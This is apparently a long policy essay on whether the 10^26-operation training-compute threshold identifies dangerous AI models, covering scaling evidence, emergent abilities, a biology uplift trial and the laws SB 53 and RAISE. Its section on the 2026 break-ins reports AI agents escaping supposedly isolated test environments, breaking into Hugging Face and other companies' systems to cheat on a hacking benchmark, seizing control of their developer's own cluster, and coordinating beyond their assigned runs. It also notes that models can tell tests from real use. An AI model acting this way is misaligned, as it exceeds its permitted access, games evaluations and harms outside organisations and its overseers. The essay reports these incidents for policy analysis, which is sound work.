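A user can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute to run it, with no increase in training compute. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it tested the model on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of them. When it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, it solved 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a separate program to pick the best, it solved 93%.

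That is a moderate gain for a thousandfold increase in running costs. Few businesses would pay for it on every question, though someone with one very important question might. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a much larger substitution, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations matches a 10^26 one through repeated attempts and longer reasoning.

Distillation saves compute in training itself. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, is a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI's 2026 review reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and that training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But BERT had to be trained first, and DistilBERT was slightly worse. Distillation alone is therefore a better explanation of how low-compute models catch up than of how a new frontier model appears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and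 Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

Decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over many distant sites, makes training compute harder to check but does not change what the count means. It gives no extra capability per operation, and the slow connections probably waste some computation. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. The run used about 1 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, which is less than a thousandth of the American threshold. The executive order's rule on computing clusters covered only machines in a single data center with fast connections. A company that divided a 10^26 run among ten smaller sites would still have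 had to report the model to the government, but none of the sites would have appeared in the reports on clusters.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Most of this evidence comes from outside estimates, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic disclosed some information on December 4, 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less. He credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains.

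More than three years after the 10^26 FLOP figure first appeared in print, a leading developer reported that some of its frontier models were below it. The case for using compute as a first filter depends on the leading models being above the line, so this is a serious problem for the claim that new dangers will appear first in the largest models.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there noted that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures.

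Anthropic also had an interest in making the disclosure, which supports the lower legal threshold it wanted for large developers. But if its training is unusually efficient, as McCandlish believes, a lower threshold would burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company also gave up information that its rivals would like to have. With this much to lose, Anthropic had little reason to invent the statement, though that doesn't prove it true.

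On the same day, Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to an OpenAI proposal for limits based on pretraining loss. The table gives the most telling figures, taken from another Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

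| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so the OpenAI figures cannot be compared with the Anthropic ones, but the pattern within each company is the same. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text equally well before further training, with a typical probability of about 40% for the right next token, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

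These figures measure loss, not compute. A model that gains 22 points with no change in its pretraining loss may still have used far more compute in reinforcement learning, which a full count of training operations would include. Outside estimates of compute do exist for o3 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, from the newsletter tmychow, estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining alone. If both are right, o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a third of the compute.

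Anthropic's scores are less reliable for comparing its models with OpenAI's than for comparing models from the same company, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models as the public gets them. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 about 143 and o3 about 147, close to Anthropic's numbers. But Anthropic gave its own Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6, while Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists it at 164.

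### What compute still predicts

The best evidence that training compute predicts capability comes from models that differ in little else. Over eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect size and compute. An analysis in the newsletter tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or slightly better.

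GPT-4.5, which many people took as proof that scaling had failed, was roughly as good as expected from its training compute. It disappointed people because reinforcement learning had just provided a cheaper way to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

AI progress sped up around the time companies began releasing reasoning models. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by 6. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide. The index also cannot separate the gains from reinforcement learning in training from the gains from longer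 reasoning at run time.

Evidence about the very largest runs is thinner than it looks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. It identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. But Epoch AI estimated some of the compute figures in its list of large models, including those for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the models' benchmark scores. Those estimates assume that compute and capability are correlated, so they can't be used to test whether they are. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders who reasoned this way overestimated the compute, at least for Anthropic.

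The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

McCandlish said that compute remained an important foundation of AI research. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. But he also thought that, as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

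The two statements are consistent because a company's total compute differs from the compute used to train one model. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments and little for the final training runs that count toward a threshold. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, yet most of the models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of that money pays for running Claude for customers, but much of the rest goes to finding ways to make the next training run cheaper.

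## Does greater capability bring danger, and does it begin at large scale?

Even if training compute predicted capability perfectly, a threshold at 10^26 operations would still need a link from capability to danger. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both took that link for granted. It contains three claims that people on both sides tend to run together:

- more capable models can do more harm;
- new dangers appear abruptly, without warning, as models grow;
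- danger shows up first in the largest models.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Models could become steadily more dangerous without abrupt jumps, and a small model built for one purpose could be the first to cause terrible harm. A first filter of the kind Heim and Koessler proposed depends mostly on the claim about the largest models, though abrupt jumps would make the filter more urgent.

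### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

The claim that dangers appear abruptly draws mostly on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On a graph, the score stays near random guessing as compute grows, then climbs.

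Experts can mistake an ability that needs more scale for one that needs a different design. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later did better than guessing without a major redesign. If a dangerous ability emerged in the same way, tests of today's models would not reveal it in advance.

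But the same paper gives little support to any particular threshold. Its list of about two dozen emergent abilities starts at 9 × 10^19 operations and ends with PaLM's result, 40 times below 10^26, with new abilities appearing throughout that range. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data can let smaller models gain it.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that many jumps come from how researchers score the test. As an invented example, suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. Suppose also that the model's loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in compute, all digits are equally hard, and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting one digit right is then e^(−loss), and the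 chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

| Training compute | Loss per digit | One digit right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.6 | 20% | about 0% |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10^23 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 10^24 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10^25 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10^26 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each digit, but its score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. At 10^22 operations it gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so a test with a few hundred questions would probably record no correct answers. The jump also comes later when answers are longer. With hundred-digit answers, the same model would score under 1% at 10^26 operations and reach 29% only at 10^28.

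Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. According to Quanta Magazine, when they scored addition problems digit by digit, larger models got steadily more digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that the jumps exist only because of the chosen metric. The institute's article suggested that this finding might end the fear of large models with unpredictable abilities.

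Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even while scores looked no better than chance. But they did not think the scoring method fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and because they could not predict from the smooth loss curve where a jump would come.

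The dispute has since narrowed but not ended. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps in ability but not others. For instance, models trained in the same way from different random starting points can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. The average over many runs rises gradually, while any single run may flip from one group to the other. A developer who pays for one very large run cares about that run, not the average. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

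This research supports Hooker's doubts about an inflection point, but harm need not arrive as smoothly as the skills behind it. A ten-step break-in works only if every step does, so the damage follows the right-hand column of the table, not the middle one. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues is useful for forecasting, because regulators who measure progress step by step might foresee harm that will surprise those who test only for complete success.

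### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best experiment on whether capable models help people do dangerous things measured progress in both ways. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

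The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The team had registered its main measure, completion of the three central tasks, in advance.

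Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is well within chance. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, though 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but hardly anyone in either group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the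 step. As in the ten-digit example, there were steady gains on individual steps but almost none on whole tasks. The effect on whole tasks could grow with more capable models, or it could stay small.

The trial is also relevant to the 10^26 threshold because participants in the AI group could use GPT-4.5. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and GPT-4.5 ten times that, which would put GPT-4.5 above the American threshold. Beginners with access to it did not gain the skills of virologists. However, participants chose their own models, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of GPT-4.5.

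Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and the models tested are now more than a year old. But the team also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and a real attacker would not have that help.

At about the same time, developers were reaching a more worried conclusion from their own tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies were right to add safeguards on that basis, but failing to rule out help is much weaker than finding evidence of it, and it is little guide to how large the danger is. Models had already outscored experts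 on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and the trial suggests that such scores overstate what a beginner can do at the bench with a model's help.

On biology, Lofgren's 2024 complaint about missing evidence held up fairly well through the summer of 2025. But the trial does not show that Midha's stronger view, that catastrophic misuse is science fiction, is right. A modest improvement at almost every step is roughly what one would expect early on if the worry were correct.

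### Why biology got a lower line

The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models without explaining why. A plausible reason is that a general language model trains on text about many subjects, so only a small share of its computation goes to biology. If one token in a thousand concerned molecular biology, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 10^23 of them on the subject. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences could match that with 10^23 operations in total.

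That share is only an illustration, and the drafters may have chosen a round number near the biological models of the time, but the principle is sound. A general model trained with 10^23 operations is just past the scale at which such models learn to add three-digit numbers in Wei and colleagues' list, while a protein model trained with the same compute is among the largest of its kind.

These specialised models also pose a different danger from chatbots. They predict or propose sequences, which someone with training and a laboratory must then judge and use. The fear is that they could extend what experts can do, whereas chatbots could increase the number of people able to cause harm at all. A threshold of 10^26 operations might cover the chatbots but would miss the specialised models.

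General and specialised models can also be used together. In the 2025 trial, the chatbots often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, which is one reason they helped so little with that part of the work. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. A tool well below the general threshold could therefore supply accuracy that the largest general models lacked.

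There is still little evidence for or against the lower threshold. But by including it, the order's drafters conceded that the amount of compute at which danger begins depends on the training data. Newsom's remark that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones rests on the same point.

### The break-ins of 2026

Evidence about cyberattacks looks different. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own.

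OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can turn known software flaws into working attacks, when they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

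Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on July 30. The company had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case in test runs that the first review had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. In every case Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

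| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Ran its code on 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
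| Anthropic internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real |

OpenAI later disclosed six more reports of worrying model behavior (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). A California press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models left test environments but does not list them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's 2025 safety law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

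The known damage was small, far below the mass casualties or $500 million of losses in SB 1047. Outside experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says it had not, because OpenAI had asked it to solve a task and it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the word fits behavior so far from what OpenAI intended. They differ mostly over the word, since both accept that the agent broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says that no human directed it to. The governor's September order had left that question open.

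More capable models can do more harm in cybersecurity, and they have done some. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years and that the models' abilities were what had changed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes risks that were once hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns". LeCun's 2024 charge of wild overestimation now seems hard to defend without at least exempting cyberattacks.

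Capability was only part of the cause, however. Anthropic rates its internal research model as roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but the research model stopped once it identified its target as real, while Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the open internet. That difference may be partly luck, since the research model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. The models differed more clearly in a simulated version, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, though it could not find a single root cause of the original behavior.

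That supports Hooker's complaint that counting operations doesn't capture how a developer has trained its model to behave. The environment also mattered. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated one. Stephen Casper, who defends process regulation, said that OpenAI's tests appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored.

### The largest models, or the newest?

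Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the models in these incidents took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI describes its research model only as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, so Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 quite likely did, but he named neither.

Hacking skill seems to be concentrated at the frontier. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the May 2026 results on ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other model solved fewer than 15. A regulator who had tested only the newest top models of the two leading companies would have found nearly all of the ability that the benchmark measures. Transformer predicted in 2024 that danger would first appear among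 the leaders, and on this evidence it did. The published figures are not enough to determine whether it first appeared above the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

The benchmark was less useful for predicting which models would cause trouble. Opus 4.7 was among the models that solved fewer than 15 tasks, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Yet in its July review, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7's attack had the most serious impact of the three incidents then known. The company said that none of the three required finding a complex flaw. The models kept trying simple attacks for 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. A weaker model with enough persistence and an open connection could presumably do the same.

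OpenAI found that the Hugging Face incident came mainly from agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which is compute spent after training. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to share discoveries, so they pooled the computing power of many runs and could do more than any one of them could alone. A count of training operations includes none of the compute used in these runs. Hooker warned of this change in risk in 2024, and the incident is a better example of it than any available then.

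OpenAI also expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, a filter that catches a danger in the largest models first gives people some time to prepare, perhaps less than a year based on Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly open models catch up. Defenders of thresholds never promised much more, and several months could be valuable to the people who have to repair the software. But such a short lead is a weak basis for a rule that treats models below the threshold as safe.

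The incidents give one reason to favor rules that begin with training. All the break-ins happened during testing, and the main OpenAI model and one of Anthropic's were prototypes that the companies had no plans to release. Ng's preferred law, which would regulate applications, would not have applied because there was no application. A duty that began with a training run, as in the executive order and SB 1047, could have covered an unreleased model if the run was large enough.

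The incidents also show a weakness in the tests that come after the filter, on which both Heim and Koessler's proposal and Newsom's call to look at actual risks depend. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, models insisted that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The company has since added tests modelled on the incidents and expects that other gaps remain.

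## Whom the line should reach: the laws that kept 10^26 and the 2026 fight over 10^25

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another Scott Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It keeps the 10^26 figure from SB 1047 and applies to developers of models trained with more than that many operations. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, was attacking it for setting its threshold at 10^25.

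The 10^26 threshold remained in use after both of the texts that made it famous were gone. In 2024 the dispute was mostly about whether a count of operations could identify dangerous models. In 2025 and 2026 legislators largely accepted the count as a rough first cut, and the dispute moved to which companies should carry the duties. The answer often depends more on a company's revenue than on the number of operations it uses in training.

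### The advice Newsom asked for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he sought advice on frontier models from Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and took no position on any particular bill.

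The group sorted thresholds by what they measure: the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of training, including compute; the model's performance on tests; or the model's impact, such as how many people use it. The group preferred compute among the measures of cost, but for most purposes it advised legislators to combine compute with another measure.

Bommasani and colleagues also thought the trigger for a rule should depend on its purpose, so rules such as disclosure, outside assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents might need different triggers. A user count makes sense for incident reports because harm from ordinary failures grows with the number of users. It is useless for a duty to guard a model's weights during training, when the model has no users. The researchers wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric when it stopped working, not only raise or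 lower the figure.

The report by California's experts defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models (general-purpose models that many products can build on) and gives eight examples from March 2025. One is xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. Another is Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. If Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, as it did its other Llama 3 models, the usual formula gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. In June 2025 the experts still counted Llama 3.3 as a frontier model, though SB 53 would leave it out.

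### SB 53's two tiers

SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does afterward, a point the executive order had left unclear. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

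Every frontier developer has a few light duties, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). When it releases a frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who work on that risk have whistleblower protection.

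The heavier duties apply only to the large developers. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must summarize their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders took part in it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the state in writing.

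None of this blocks a release. SB 53 omits the outside audits, shutdown capability and judgment of no unreasonable risk that SB 1047 would have required. The largest civil penalty is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in revenue earns in less than a day. The committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach". Nearly all of it is what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, so a fairly inaccurate threshold does little harm to the companies above it.

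The revenue condition protects smaller developers, as the $100 million training-cost condition did in SB 1047, but unlike that condition it does not offset cheaper chips. The line stays at 10^26 while the price of reaching it falls. If prices halve every two years, the run that Clark priced at $104 million in 2024 would cost about $26 million in 2028, and a modest start-up could become a frontier developer. It would owe only the light duties, though, so covering it by mistake would burden it little.

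### Who may change the number

Industry groups also opposed SB 53, and legislators narrowed it several times in response. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a version of the bill that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law would keep up with the technology. The final version removed that power, which is the change that matters most for the 10^26 threshold. Instead, the California Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

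This makes SB 53 more rigid than the executive order or SB 1047, both of which let officials revise the figure. Hooker's complaint about hard-coded thresholds fits SB 53 well, though it was somewhat unfair to the other two. Legislators had a reason for the change, since companies dislike a threshold that an elected prosecutor can move. But Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a working mechanism to adapt thresholds, and an annual letter to the legislature is a weak one.

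The threshold's rigidity matters because most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes. A company with one model above 10^26 has to publish a risk summary for that model, but not for a model it trained with 9 × 10^25. If something goes badly wrong with the smaller model, the law encourages the company to report it but does not require it to. McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so California's main disclosure rules probably do not cover most of that year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but the law was supposed to make such publication mandatory.

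The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. Pho had reported that SB 53 did not cover it, and the likely reason is in the committee's list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents hurt nobody and did far less damage than that. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the agents' conduct met that description is arguable. Lowering the compute line to 10^25 would not have settled whether the law covered the break-in, because the definition of an incident was too narrow for models of any size.

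### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. The distillation clause closed a loophole that California's law leaves open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue line. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. A developer that complies with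 one of these laws already meets most of the requirements of the others, which gives each legislature a reason not to move its line alone.

### Triggers based on the company

The $500 million line goes a small way toward a larger idea, that the law should single out companies rather than models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They suggested using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, and gave a figure around $1 billion as an example.

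The argument is that much of a developer's safety depends on how well the company protects its research secrets, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its managers act on bad test results, none of which is a property of any single model. A rule triggered by the size of one training run therefore relies on a narrow measure of the company. That measure was also becoming less complete, because developers had started to improve models with reinforcement learning, distillation and long reasoning at run time, which a count of pretraining operations does not capture.

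Ball thought the executive order's threshold was a plausible first draft. That seems about right, since its drafters expected the government to replace the figure. It also implies that a legislature that copies the figure into a statute two years later has skipped the revision.

Events since then mostly support the two authors. The main OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and a company-wide duty would cover it without anyone having to establish its training compute. Kaplan has suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26. A law based on single runs could miss that developer, but a spending trigger would cover it, because the company would still spend billions on experiments.

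A spending trigger has its own blind spots. A company could put a billion dollars a year into self-driving cars and never train anything that could help with a pathogen. In the other direction, a small team with a much better method would escape until its accounts caught up with its models, and by then the model might be public. Spending also says less about danger than compute does. Its real merit is that it selects organizations big enough to do the paperwork, which is a good reason to adopt it and a different reason from the one people gave for 10^26. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*. Any such trigger would cover his employer.)

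Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, from July 2025, had also suggested financial cutoffs, at about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending, and invited start-ups to propose better ones.

### Triggers based on tested capability

In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules that follow a system's actual risks. The most literal way to do that is to base the duties on what a model can do, so that they apply to any model that gives a beginner real help with a virus, regardless of the size of its training run.

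No American law yet uses such a trigger to decide whom it covers. Transformer's objection about the cost of testing every model applies unless the trigger also has a size condition, which would make it a compute or company threshold with an added test.

SB 53 takes the second route and leaves the extra step to the companies. Each large developer, rather than the state, sets the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe them in its safety framework. Two companies could test the same ability, get the same result and reach different conclusions about what it requires of them, and both would comply as long as each followed its own published framework.

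A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI and training compute above 10^26. It adds a separate test of "frontier capability". These criteria are thorough, but a company near several of the thresholds would need lawyers, accountants and engineers to find out whether the act covered it.

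### Anthropic's 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations written mainly for Congress. Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover a developer that meets both of two conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

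The compute line is a tenth of California's and the same as the European Union's. The resemblance to Europe is superficial, because the EU presumes systemic risk for any model above that line, whatever the size of the company.

The company condition in Anthropic's proposal also differs from California's in two ways. SB 53 counts all revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained a 10^26 model would immediately be a large frontier developer, while Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI. The proposal also has an alternative test of $1 billion in spending, which would cover a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no revenue. SB 53 has no spending test, so that laboratory would owe only the light duties, however powerful its models.

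Covered developers would have to do more than SB 53 requires. They would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and publish a risk report at least every six months on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start using an independent evaluator with access to their best models and to unredacted reports, and the evaluator would publish its own review. They would also run a security program and test it with simulated attacks. Penalties would grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

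The proposal would also close the gap in SB 53 that McCandlish's disclosure later revealed. The half-yearly report would have to cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any much riskier model it uses internally, so the size of each model would matter little once a company is covered by the proposal.

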